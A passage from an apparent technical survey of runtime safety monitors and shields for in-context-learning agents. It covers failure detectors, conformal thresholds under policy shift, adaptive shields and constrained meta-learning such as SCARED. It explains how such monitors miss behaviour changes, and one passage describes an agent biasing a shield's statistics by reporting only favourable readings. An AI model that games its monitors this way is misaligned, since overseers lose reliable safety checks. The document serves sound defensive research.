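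Other detectors monitor the agent's actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which detects erratic failures by measuring how much the distribution of a policy's actions changes over time. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures both the overall size of the planned movements and the squared difference between the robot's new plan and the overlapping part of its previous plan. High values often precede failure in robots with a fixed policy, which hesitate or make large corrections when they are in trouble. But an in-context learner also revises its plan when it finds a better one, and neither measure distinguishes this from a robot in trouble.

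The reverse error may be worse. Once the robot at the fork has settled on the high-cost branch, it may drive there with a steady plan and small movements, so those two numbers would look normal. Detectors of this kind also learn from labels of task success, and a run can succeed while exceeding its cost budget.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a detector performs on a policy other than the one it learned from. The tests used real robot arms and several policies, including ACT, which learns by imitation, and π0.5, a vision-language-action model. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

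| Runs used for training | Runs used for testing | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | π0.5 | 0.87 |
| ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 |
| ACT | ACT | 0.93 |
| π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 shows a wider range of behavior than ACT, including recoveries. In a task where the robot must pick up a toy lion and then a banana, ACT may fail after missing the lion, while π0.5 may take the banana and come back for the lion. A detector that has seen only ACT's runs may mistake the recovery for a failure.

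These two policies are separate and have fixed weights, so comparing them is only an analogy for one policy that changes in context. The comparison still suggests that a monitor's training runs should include an agent that has a long context and has learned to recover, as well as a beginner. However, Huang and colleagues report that their detector can transfer to other policies without retraining, which suggests that some signs of trouble are common to many robots.

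### Guarantees that need exchangeable runs

Most of these detectors set their threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs few assumptions about the data. In the simplest version, an engineer records the highest failure score from each of n successful runs and sets the threshold q to the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. A new successful run then never scores above q with probability at least 1 − α.

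This guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of failures the detector misses, because the calculation doesn't use failed runs. It also averages over runs, so it can hold overall and still be poor for the robot's current situation.

The proof assumes the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old runs and the new one is equally likely. An in-context learner's episodes on a task are not exchangeable, because the fortieth comes from an agent that has read the first thirty-nine. If calibration used early episodes, the guarantee does not carry over to later ones.

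How much of the guarantee remains depends on the size of the shift. The guarantee is for coverage, the probability that a new score stays within the threshold. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) and *C-GRPO* (2026) state theorems that limit the loss of coverage to the total-variation distance between the calibration data and the new data. If runs before and after learning differ only at the fork, that distance is 0.75, so coverage guaranteed at 0.9 could fall to 0.15 in the worst case. In *C-GRPO*, a language model calibrated on school mathematics kept its coverage well above the theoretical minimum on much harder science questions.

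*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a safety monitor fails almost completely. A car plans a route past a pedestrian, who moves away as the car comes near. The planner predicts the pedestrian's path without allowing for this reaction, and conformal prediction surrounds the predicted path with a tube meant to contain the pedestrian in 90% of runs. The car then updates its plan, which changes how the pedestrian moves. When the researchers calibrated the tube only once, the share of runs in which it contained the pedestrian fell to near zero.

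Recalibrating after every episode did not solve the problem on its own. The tube still failed in the early episodes, although each recalibration used 1,000 runs, because it was always fitted to the previous plan. The repair was to widen it in advance:

r_{j+1} = q_j + β‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖,

where r_{j+1} is the radius of the tube for the next episode, q_j the radius that fits the latest data, ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖ the largest change in the car's controls at any step, and β a bound on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to such a change. With this margin the coverage stayed at its target, and the radius settled at about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the tubes that failed.

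A shift does not always cause such harm. The same researchers flew a simulated quadcopter among five others that had learned to avoid collisions. Every calibration method they tried kept it safe, apparently because the other quadcopters hardly reacted when it changed its plan.

### Repairs

The most principled repair for a critic is to give it the context. Its target becomes

Q(s, H, a) = c(s, a) + E[ Σ_{a′} π_θ(a′ | s′, H′) Q(s′, H′, a′) ],

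where H′ is H with the latest step added. Because θ is frozen, this target never changes, and it includes the effect of everything the agent will learn later in the episode. At the fork, an ideal critic of this kind outputs 0.5 when the context is nearly empty and 8 when it is full of rewards from the costly branch. But its training data, like any test before deployment, can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible contexts. The same applies to failure detectors that read H.

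Pessimistic estimates avoid that problem but reduce performance. The extreme version assumes the worst continuation, replacing the minimum in the equation for Q* with a maximum. It gives "advance" a value of 10 for every policy, so the robot never reaches the free branch either. A milder version adds the bound nεR to the old critic's output. If the engineers can guarantee that the probability at the fork changes by at most 0.1, the corrected value is 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5.

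Designers often make predictions pessimistic by training an ensemble of critics and using the highest output. This helps where data are scarce, because the critics' outputs differ there. It may not help at all at "advance". Every critic was trained on many records of the early robot advancing, so they all output about 0.5. Their uncertainty is about the average outcome in the records, and the records don't show that the robot will change.

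Recalibrating a monitor during deployment uses the agent's latest behaviour, but it lags behind a fast learner. Conformal prediction needs at least nine comparable runs to set a finite threshold at α = 0.1, and at least 99 at α = 0.01. By then, an in-context learner's behaviour may have changed. Frozen weights make it easier to collect enough runs, because engineers can copy the agent with its present context and run the copy a thousand times. However, this requires a good simulator, and the runs describe the agent only as it was when it was copied.

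A running test can reveal that an old calibration no longer holds. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* proposes ranking each new data point against the earlier ones and converting the rank into a p-value. If nothing has shifted, the p-values are spread evenly, and a fair bet against that pattern should not make money on average. Steadily growing winnings are therefore evidence of a shift. This evidence takes time to build up, so a single sudden exploratory action could cause harm before the test detects the shift.

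Another approach is to limit the change itself. Prinster and colleagues start from a policy π_0 whose risk is acceptable and restrict the new policy π_t to

π(a | x) ∝ min( π_t(a | x), β π_0(a | x) ),

where x is what the agent observes and β is a cap on how much more likely than before an action may become, before rescaling. They use the old policy's data, reweighted for the new action probabilities, to find a cap that keeps the average risk within a chosen limit. At the fork, β = 1 reduces the weight of the costly branch from 0.8 to 0.05 and leaves the free branch at 0.2. After rescaling, the costly branch has probability 0.2, and the expected cost falls from 8 to 2. A smaller β lowers it further.

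For an in-context learner, the two distributions would be easy to compare by running the frozen network once with the current context and once with a saved early one. Prinster and colleagues tested policies that changed through fine-tuning and similar updates, so applying their method to in-context learning is an extrapolation. Long episodes are a serious obstacle because a probability ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 steps compounds to about 117, and reweighted data become very noisy at such ratios. The method also assumes that the world stays the same and that the old policy sometimes took the actions in question.

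A policy-dependent monitor's failures do less damage when safety doesn't rest on the monitor alone. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) combines an anomaly detector, which determines when a drone or aircraft should stop relying on its camera, with a separate planner that always keeps a safe fallback within reach. A false alarm reduces performance somewhat, but the fallback is safe. A missed alarm is still dangerous, and the detector needs calibration trials from the new conditions. It detects errors in perception, so a designer would have to adapt it to catch changes in policy.

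The table sorts the monitors by their assumptions about the policy. All of them also depend on the quality of their model or data.

| Monitor | What it assumes about the policy | Effect of in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety value V, or a shield computed as a game | Nothing about the agent; the fallback must be stable | Guarantee holds |
| Best-continuation critic Q* | Nothing, if the shield checks every later action | Target stays correct; estimates may be poor in new states |
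| Worst-continuation critic | Nothing | Target stays correct, but it blocks many useful actions |
| Critic or simulation of a fixed fallback | The fallback takes over as planned | Stays correct for that fallback |
| Search of all action sequences up to a horizon | Nothing up to the horizon | Misses only later harm |
| Critic Q^π without the context | The agent keeps following π | Error of up to nεR |
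| Critic that reads H | The map from (s, H) to actions is fixed | Target stays correct; most contexts are untested |
| Simulation of the current policy with H held fixed | The agent learns nothing before the horizon | Misses changes of plan on the way |
| Failure or anomaly detector | Safe behavior resembles the training runs | False alarms on exploration; misses smooth but costly behavior |
| Conformal threshold, calibrated once | Old and new runs are exchangeable | Guarantee shrinks with the shift |
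| Conformal threshold with a margin for policy change | The size of the next change has a known bound | Holds while the bound does |

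## When the shield must learn the environment too

The safety value V comes from a model of the world, and its guarantee depends on that model being correct. Developers use in-context learners where they cannot specify the task in advance, so they often cannot give the shield an exact model either. They can start the shield with pessimistic assumptions and relax these as measurements come in. The shield then learns about the world from its measurements while the agent learns about the same world from its context.

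### A road with unknown grip

A car on a level road can brake at μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and g is about 10 metres per second squared. It stops from speed v within v²/(2μg). The car in the emergency-braking example had μ = 0.8, so it needed 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

Suppose the designers know only that μ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A shield that has to work for every value in this interval must assume 0.2 and keep 100 metres free at that speed. If μ is really 0.6, 33 metres would be enough.

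Each time the car brakes, its sensors measure μ with a random error. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. There is then a 0.001 probability that the average of n readings is too high by more than 3.09 × 0.1/√n. Subtracting this margin from the average gives a new lower bound. The shield doesn't need to update the upper end of the interval, because extra grip never makes the car stop later. The table assumes that every batch of readings averages 0.6.

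| New readings in the batch | Interval for μ | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Top speed with 40 m free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 to 0.80 | 100 m | 12.6 m/s |
| 1 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 69 m | 15.3 m/s |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.80 | 45 m | 18.9 m/s |
| 16 | 0.52 to 0.80 | 38 m | 20.4 m/s |

The chance that at least one of the three updates is wrong is at most 0.003. Halving the margin takes four times as many readings, so most of the reduction comes from the early readings.

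### One proof for every bound

For a car on a level road, the shield can redo its safety calculation after each update by dividing two numbers. For most systems, redoing the calculation at runtime would take far too long. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety once, before deployment, and leave the bounds in the proof as variables.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound θ_lo and an upper bound φ_hi. Under the strongest braking command, −B, the train is certain to slow down at a rate of at least θ_lo·B − φ_hi. At position x and speed v, the shield therefore maintains the condition

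x + v² / (2(θ_lo·B − φ_hi)) ≤ e.

An expert then proves four statements for all possible values of the bounds:

- every state that meets the condition is safe;
- if the bounds are true, every action that the shield admits preserves the condition;
- the shield always admits at least one action;
- tightening a bound never turns an acceptable state into an unacceptable one.

Without the last statement, a new measurement could leave the train in a state for which the shield has no safe action.

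At runtime, an inference module tightens the bounds, using weighted averages and a margin as in the car example. Each update uses part of a safety budget, the total probability of a wrong inference that the designers accept (unrelated to the cost budget δ). The module skips any update that would exceed the remaining budget. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay fixed, and the agent can keep learning within them.

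Choosing when to use the budget is a problem in itself. With a budget of 0.003, the car's designers could have waited for all 21 readings and made one update, which would have given a lower bound of 0.54 instead of 0.52, but the car would have driven as if on ice until then. Feng and colleagues leave such decisions to an inference policy, which can itself be a trained network, because a poor decision reduces performance but not safety.

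Their theorem guarantees that the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the safety budget, if the start meets the condition, the initial bounds are true and the environment fits the model. With probability at least 1 − ε, every bound the shield ever uses is true, and the condition then carries over from each step to the next. As in the safety filter theorem, the guarantee holds whatever the agent proposes.

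The guarantee extends to a family of environments, such as tracks with different slopes. The bounds return to their initial values at the start of each episode, and the inference module gets a new budget. Over n episodes, the probability of any failure is at most nε. In the experiments ε was 10⁻⁷ per episode, so the risk over a million episodes would be at most 10%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation with agents that learn by updating their weights. "Fixed shield" in the table means the same shield with its inference module switched off.

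| Task | Return without shield | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, low sensor noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes. The theorem predicts this for simulators that match the model, so the returns are more informative than the crash counts. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward that the fixed shield lost.

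In every task except the first, the environment changed between episodes. The policy received the current bounds and the remaining budget as inputs, so it could adapt within an episode without changing its weights. An in-context learner adapts similarly, but from its full record, which these agents did not have.

All this depends on an expert who can write the equations. Software completed 27 of the 32 proofs the case studies required with little or no help, and an experienced user can do each of the other five in under an hour.

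### Hidden parameters and unknown probabilities

A trained network can take the place of hand-written equations. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, consider robots whose friction, mass or gravity changes between episodes without any direct sign. They predict the next state as

f(s, a) = b_1·g_1(s, a) + … + b_k·g_k(s, a),

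where the functions g_i are networks trained in advance. At runtime, a least-squares fit to the transitions seen so far supplies the coefficients b_i, which go to both the policy and the shield. No weights change. The agent is therefore an in-context learner of a restricted kind, because its record influences its actions only through k numbers.

This shield draws candidate actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and discards those that come too close to danger. Conformal prediction sets the safety margin. The guarantee is much weaker than that of a proof, because it covers only the long-run average cost per step and loosens as the prediction errors grow. In simulated robot tasks, Kwon and colleagues report a better balance of reward and safety than the methods they compared it with, even with parameter values absent from training.

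In other problems, designers know which states each action might lead to but not the probabilities. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count the outcomes while the agent explores and recompute the shield from the counts. The shield allows an action if the agent could then continue in some way that keeps the risk of failure over the next h steps below a threshold. Their agents learn by updating a table of action values.

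The counts can give either a single estimate of each probability or an interval. With intervals, the designer must also choose whether the shield uses the worst or the best case. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and allows it.

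Even with exact probabilities, such a threshold does not limit the total risk. Suppose an action fails 1% of the time and otherwise returns the agent to the same state, where a risk-free action is also available. With a threshold of 1%, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose the risk-free one afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action a hundred times has a 63% chance of failing. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) makes the general point that standard probabilistic shields do not bound the chance of ever reaching a bad state. It also proves that no shield can both enforce such a bound and be maximally permissive.

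### When conditions change faster than anyone adapts

Measurements go out of date. Suppose it starts to rain after the car's last update and μ drops from 0.6 to 0.3. At 20 metres per second the car now needs 67 metres to stop, but the shield keeps only 38 free. If the car brakes at the last permitted moment, it hits the obstacle at 13 metres per second.

If the designers know how quickly conditions can vary, they can allow for it. In one version of the train example, the slope of the track is unknown, but its effect changes by at most k per metre. A bound measured at one place loosens by k with every metre travelled until a new measurement replaces it or it returns to its worst-case value. This handles gradual change from place to place, but sudden rain would need a similar limit on change over time, and there may be no such limit tight enough to be useful.

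LILAC+ takes a less formal approach. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, forecasts the operating conditions H steps ahead and computes the ratio

ρ = v_req / v_cap.

Here H is a number of steps, not the agent's context. The required speed v_req is the forecast change divided by H. The available speed v_cap is the largest recent change from which the safety layer recovered without using its fallback. If ρ exceeds 1, the method tightens its limits on quantities such as the gap to the car in front.

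The test was a simulated motorway merge in which traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise kept changing. An agent without constraints committed 165 violations per run on average. Fixed constraints reduced this to 4.8, and LILAC+ reduced it to 1.6. LILAC+ earned 8% less reward than the fixed constraints did, so some of the improvement may come from caution. But it also kept smaller clearances, which suggests better timing. The detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not show whether LILAC+ could detect a change from sensor data.

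An in-context learner would need a different definition of v_cap. The agent in this experiment learned by updating its weights, and v_cap measured how the safety layer recovered. When conditions shift, a frozen network's speed of adaptation depends on what is already in its context, and a long record from the dry road could slow it down.

### Reachability inside a learned world model

Some hazards are hard to put into equations at all. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. They trained a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a vector z, called the latent state, and predicts how z changes after each action. A second network learned from labelled images to output a margin ℓ(z) that is negative when there has been a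 spill. The safety Bellman equation then applies to z instead of the physical state:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] },

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. The equation again contains no term for the agent's policy, and Nakamura and colleagues put one and the same filter around a human operator and around two policies that had learned by imitation.

On a driving problem that a computer can solve exactly, the filter saw only camera images and the car's heading. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states in which a perfect controller would have succeeded. A similar network with access to the true state avoided it from 246. In a simulation where an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of runs, which is still far from a guarantee of safety. In one run, it classified failure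 as unavoidable 14 steps before the blocks had fallen.

Even if the equation were solved perfectly, the filter would be safe only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier. When the researchers trained a world model on a car that never turned right, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in every state that required a right turn. This made it too cautious, because it picks the best available action and had one fewer to choose from. Hazards missing from the data should make the filter too permissive. If no bag in the training data ever tore, the filter has no basis for predicting that one will. Prediction errors also accumulate, so during training the researchers restarted each imagined run from a real image after 25 steps.

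An exploring agent is likely to leave the training data, and a new task can also change what counts as failure. According to Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a latent filter usually has to be retrained when the definition of failure changes. They trained one filter that takes the constraint as a written sentence. It reduced violations but transferred only partly to constraints it had not been trained on.

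### Two learners and one stream of data

A shield that learns at runtime depends on the agent for its data, and the agent can only do what the shield admits. This can bring learning to a halt. Suppose a robot can take a safe detour or cross a ledge from which it slips with an unknown probability, and the limit is 20%. Before any crossing, the probability could be anything, so a robust shield blocks the ledge. If the true figure is 1%, about 106 crossings would be enough to establish that the ledge is acceptable. The robot makes none, and the interval never shrinks. (The number comes from Hoeffding's inequality. After n tries, the true probability lies within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the observed share, except with probability δ, here 0.001.)

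An optimistic shield allows the ledge until the data rule it out. If the true probability of falling is 50%, ruling it out takes about 43 crossings and 21 falls. Brorholt and colleagues describe this trade-off between safety and exploration as a central difficulty of their approach. Their robust shield does collect data in states where every action might lead to failure, because there it allows the actions closest to the safest one.

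Collecting the data beforehand separates the two learners. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probabilities from sampled transitions, then computes the shield. But someone has to collect those samples without a shield, which in the ledge example involves falling.

The difficulty disappears when the informative actions are safe. The car measures friction by braking, which is also its fallback, so the shield gets another reading each time it intervenes. In the river task, the robot learned to walk to the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the water until it saw the bridge, so the shield never had to allow a risky step to learn where the bridge was.

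The agent and the shield may also learn at different rates. After a few episodes, an in-context learner may behave as if the road has good grip and propose 21 metres per second with 40 metres free. That speed is safe if μ is 0.6, but a shield that has used only one reading allows at most 15.3. Learning more about the road's grip then earns the agent no additional reward until the shield's next update, and if the safety budget is used up, the shield never updates again. As long as the bounds are true, learning faster than the shield costs the agent reward but doesn't make it less safe.

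When the shield relies on estimates instead of bounds, fast learning can also make the agent less safe, because the agent may repeat a wrongly admitted action many times before the shield has enough data to correct the error. In the method by Kwon and colleagues, the policy and the shield use the same coefficients, so a few misleading transitions could lead the agent to take more risks and make the shield more permissive at once.

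An agent can also corrupt the shield's statistics by selecting which readings to pass on. If the car takes 16 readings and passes on only the highest, the single-reading bound fails with probability 1.6%, although the budget records 0.1%. Feng and colleagues therefore require that the inference policy never depend on the values of the readings. Their system also uses each reading in at most one update, since the agent's later states may already reflect it.

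This rule needs particular care with an in-context learner, because its context would normally contain those readings. The designers would have to prevent the agent from choosing which readings are used, for instance by using every reading in order and in fixed-size batches. If the batch size were not fixed, the agent could stop braking as soon as the average looked favourable. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds a similar separation into a shield for arbitrary learners, using one set of data to enlarge the safe set and another to certify it.

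## Training an in-context learner to respect a cost budget

Even a shield that learns while it runs starts from some model, such as a train's braking equation or a list of the states each action might lead to. If nobody can supply a model, designers can try to train the agent itself to stay within a cost budget on tasks it has never seen. Such an agent has no separate monitor, so its safety depends on what the network learned about costs in pretraining.

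### Adapting by gradient steps

Researchers first studied this problem for agents that adapt by changing their weights. Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, looks for initial weights θ from which a small amount of further training on a new task produces a good policy. With a single gradient step of size α, it solves

maximise E_M[ J_M(θ + α∇J_M(θ)) ],

where J_M(θ) is the expected return on task M and the average runs over the training tasks. *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024) points out that methods of this family typically ignore safety when they choose the initial weights. The policy that takes the first actions on a new task may therefore be a dangerous one.

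The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty with a fixed weight w, making J_M equal to E[G] − w·E[G_c]. But w does not correspond to any particular budget. With w = 1, a run with a reward of 12 and a cost of 10 scores 2, which is higher than the score of a run with a reward of 1 and no cost, whether the budget is 5 or 50.

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim for their method, SafeMeta: every policy the agent uses while it adapts meets the cost limit. Pretraining searches for a starting policy π_0 that is within the limit on every task in the training distribution. On a new task, each adaptation step then has a closed-form solution. For the first step and a single cost it is

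π_1(a | s) ∝ π_0(a | s) · exp( (A(s, a) − u·A_c(s, a)) / η ).

The advantage A(s, a) is the extra reward that action a brings compared with the policy's average in state s, and A_c(s, a) is the extra cost. The multiplier u sets how much cost counts against reward, and a larger η makes the step smaller. If π_0 is within the limit and the step is small enough, π_1 is also within the limit and earns at least as much reward. By induction, the same holds for π_2, π_3 and so on. The safety filter theorem relies on a similar induction, but over states instead of policies, and "safe" here means that the expected cost is within the limit.

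The theorem involves a tradeoff between safety and reward. If designers allow π_0 no overspending, all adapted policies are safe, but the theorem compares their reward only with that of the best policy under a tighter limit. If designers allow some slack, the theorem compares reward with the true optimum, but the cost can exceed the limit by a bounded amount. In both cases, the induction assumes that the initial policy is safe, which may not be true on a task from outside the training distribution. The formula also uses the new task's exact advantages, which an agent has to estimate from data.

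*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) bounds the constraint violations averaged over tasks, so violations on a single task can still be large. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) proves that exploration on the test task is safe with high probability, provided that some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin. Its experiments use grid navigation problems.

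### One price for every episode

SCARED, short for Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual, leaves the weights alone after pretraining. Moeini and colleagues built it for the objective from the beginning of this reference: maximise the total return over K episodes on an unseen task, with an expected cost of at most δ in every episode. Write g_k(π) = E[G_c(τ_k)] − δ for the amount by which the k-th episode overspends. The textbook approach gives each episode its own Lagrange multiplier λ_k ≥ 0, which acts as a price on overspending:

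L(π, λ) = E[G(τ_1) + … + G(τ_K)] − λ_1·g_1(π) − … − λ_K·g_K(π).

Training then alternates between improving the policy at the current prices and raising the price wherever an episode is over budget.

Giving each episode its own penalty weight works poorly with a growing context, because the designers have to fix the number of episodes before pretraining starts. If some training runs contain fewer episodes than there are weights, the later weights get fewer updates and training becomes unstable. There is also no good reason for the weights to differ, because all the episodes share one cost function and one budget.

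A single price λ avoids this but creates another problem. Suppose δ is 10 and three episodes have expected costs of 14, 9 and 6. The overspends are 4, −1 and −4, which add up to −1, so the penalty is negative even though the first episode breaks the constraint. The policy also continues to pay for each unit of cost in the two episodes that already comply. SCARED therefore counts only the positive part of each overspend, [x]_+ = max(x, 0):

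L_Σ(π, λ) = E[G(τ_1) + … + G(τ_K)] − λ·( [g_1(π)]_+ + … + [g_K(π)]_+ ).

In the example the penalty is now 4λ, and only savings in the first episode reduce it. After the policy has improved, the price follows the worst episode:

λ ← [ λ + η·max_k g_k(π) ]_+.

Here η is a step size. The price rises by 4η in the example. Once the highest episode cost is 9, the price falls by η per round.

### Fixed points of the training rule

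A pair (π, λ) is a fixed point if π maximises L_Σ at the price λ and the update leaves λ unchanged for every sufficiently small η. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policy in any fixed point solves the original problem. At a fixed point, max_k g_k(π) is zero if λ is positive and at most zero if λ is zero, so no episode is over budget. The penalty is therefore zero for both π and π*, the best policy that keeps to the budget. Since π maximises L_Σ, its return is at least as high as that of π*.

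They also prove the converse, that every optimal policy belongs to some fixed point. The theorem assumes that expected returns and costs are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, and that an optimal policy within the budget exists. The converse also assumes that the version with K prices has the same optimal value as the original problem for some set of optimal prices. The single price must then be at least as high as the largest of them, and according to the theorem, any such price works. This is not true when the optimal policy stays strictly below the budget in every episode, because the update then lowers every positive price and the only fixed point has λ = 0.

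None of this proves that training reaches a fixed point, and Moeini and colleagues say they leave out a full convergence proof. The theorem assumes that each round finds the best of all possible policies, but a real training update only moves the network a small step towards a better one.

The implementation also differs from the theorem in how it measures overspending. It trains two critics, Q for future reward and Q_c for future cost. For an episode with a total cost of C, the network that chooses actions minimises

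−Q(s, a) + λ·1[C > δ]·Q_c(s, a),

where 1[C > δ] is 1 if the episode went over budget and 0 otherwise. C is the cost of one recorded episode, not an average, so an unlucky episode triggers the penalty even if the policy complies on average. This makes the training rule somewhat stricter than the constraint in the theorem.

In training on SafeDarkRoom, the simplest of the test environments, the single price was more stable than the version with one price per episode.

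### The remaining budget as an input

The policy takes as input the state, the context and the remaining budget B, which Moeini and colleagues call the cost-to-go. In pretraining, each task comes with a randomly drawn budget, between 1 and 15 in SafeDarkRoom, so the network is trained on the same kind of task under tight and loose limits. After deployment, an operator can make the agent more cautious by entering a smaller budget.

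Safe algorithm distillation, the main alternative, learns by imitation. Moeini and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm that also penalizes cost, and trained a transformer to predict its actions from the context and the total reward and total cost that followed in the recorded episode. These totals aren't known in advance at deployment, so the operator enters a target for each. Some pairs of targets are impossible, such as a high reward with no cost on a task where every route crosses a hazard. SCARED needs only the cost budget and tries to earn as much reward as the budget allows.

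### Three environments with hidden hazards

SafeDarkRoom is a 9 by 9 grid with 25 obstacles and one goal. The agent starts in the centre and observes only its own position. Each step onto an obstacle adds a cost of 1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 30 steps. The agent has 50 episodes on each task, so it can learn from a collision in one episode to avoid that cell in the next.

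SafeDarkMujoco moves the problem into a physics simulator with two robots, Point and Car, which sense their own position and motion but have no working range sensor. In SafeVelocity, a simulated cheetah or four-legged "ant" must stay within a hidden speed limit. The test limits were absent from training but come from the same range.

For the first two environments, the researchers wanted a harder test than new positions of the same kind. If the training goals lie on the black squares of a chessboard, for example, an agent can reach a goal on a white square by blending behaviors it already has. The researchers therefore made obstacles and goals more likely near the centre in training and near the edge in testing. The probability of placing either one in a cell at distance d from the centre is proportional to e^(−αd) in training and e^(αd) in testing. With α = 0.5, a training goal is about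 ten times as likely to be right next to the centre as in a given corner, and in testing the ratio is reversed.

Moeini and colleagues prove that the distributions of training and test goal positions separate completely as α goes to infinity. At α = 0.5, if d is the straight-line distance, the total-variation distance between them on this grid is about 0.5, where 1 would mean no overlap. The shift is substantial, but agents still see some goals near the edge in training.

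### Results

In all the environments, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as the context grew, and it outperformed every baseline. Safe algorithm distillation showed the same pattern in SafeDarkRoom but improved more slowly. In SafeDarkMujoco its return rose but its cost did not fall, and with the ant its cost rose and its return fell. MAML with a penalty did not become both safe and successful in any environment. SafeMeta earned higher returns than MAML in the velocity tasks but did not reduce its violations across episodes, even though it could update its weights.

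Moeini and colleagues attribute the failure of the two gradient methods to the fact that they keep no record across episodes. A gradient step can make a policy more cautious in general, but it is poorly suited to storing the position of one obstacle. The experiment does not isolate this explanation, because the methods also differ in their networks and training. SafeMeta's guarantee also does not extend to tasks outside its training distribution, and the edge-oriented layouts are designed to fall outside it.

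SCARED's response to different budgets is the clearest evidence that it uses its cost input. Its returns were higher with larger budgets in every environment. The highest episode cost in a deployment followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. The gradient methods performed about the same at every budget. In SafeDarkRoom, safe algorithm distillation even tended to get lower returns as its budget increased.

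The comparison with distillation is less decisive than it appears, because the distilled model was trained on only eight tasks per environment. Kwon and colleagues, who include several of SCARED's developers, report this in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Distillation did have more resources in SafeDarkRoom, with about 4 million environment steps and 25 million parameters, compared with 1 million and 6 million for SCARED. In the cheetah environment, the distilled model never incurred a cost, but its return was negative in every episode.

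### A better teacher for distillation

Kwon and colleagues replaced the PPO-Lagrangian histories with those of a hand-designed teacher, which sees only what the student will see. The teacher first searches for the hidden goal or speed limit and then exploits what it has learned. In a larger DarkRoom, with 13 by 13 cells and 50 obstacles, it tries an untested move with probability

0.1 + 0.9·min(B / B_max, 1),

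and otherwise waits, though never more than twice in a row. B_max is the largest budget used in training, here 15. With the full budget left, the teacher always tries something new, and with 5 left it does so 40% of the time. It never repeats a move that had a cost, and once it has reached the goal it follows the shortest known path without one. A safety engineer can read this exploration rule directly, although the student only approximates it.

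Varying the starting budget in the histories also helped in DarkRoom. A student trained this way incurred about 0.8 less cost per episode than one whose teacher always started with the maximum budget, and it went over budget 8.5 percentage points less often. In other environments, varying the budget sometimes raised the cost.

The researchers also added a correction at deployment, called A-Lag. A small extra network predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action, and the agent samples from

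π_λ(a) ∝ π_θ(a)·exp(−λ·ĉ(a)).

The price λ starts at zero, rises after an episode that went over budget and falls after one that stayed below it. SCARED uses its price only in pretraining, while A-Lag keeps adjusting its price as the agent runs. The table compares the distilled student with and without this addition. (They are separately trained models, so not every difference comes from the price.)

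| Task | Final return, Safe AD | Final return, A-Lag | Mean cost, Safe AD | Mean cost, A-Lag | Over budget, Safe AD | Over budget, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 0.173 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.489 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 11.80 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
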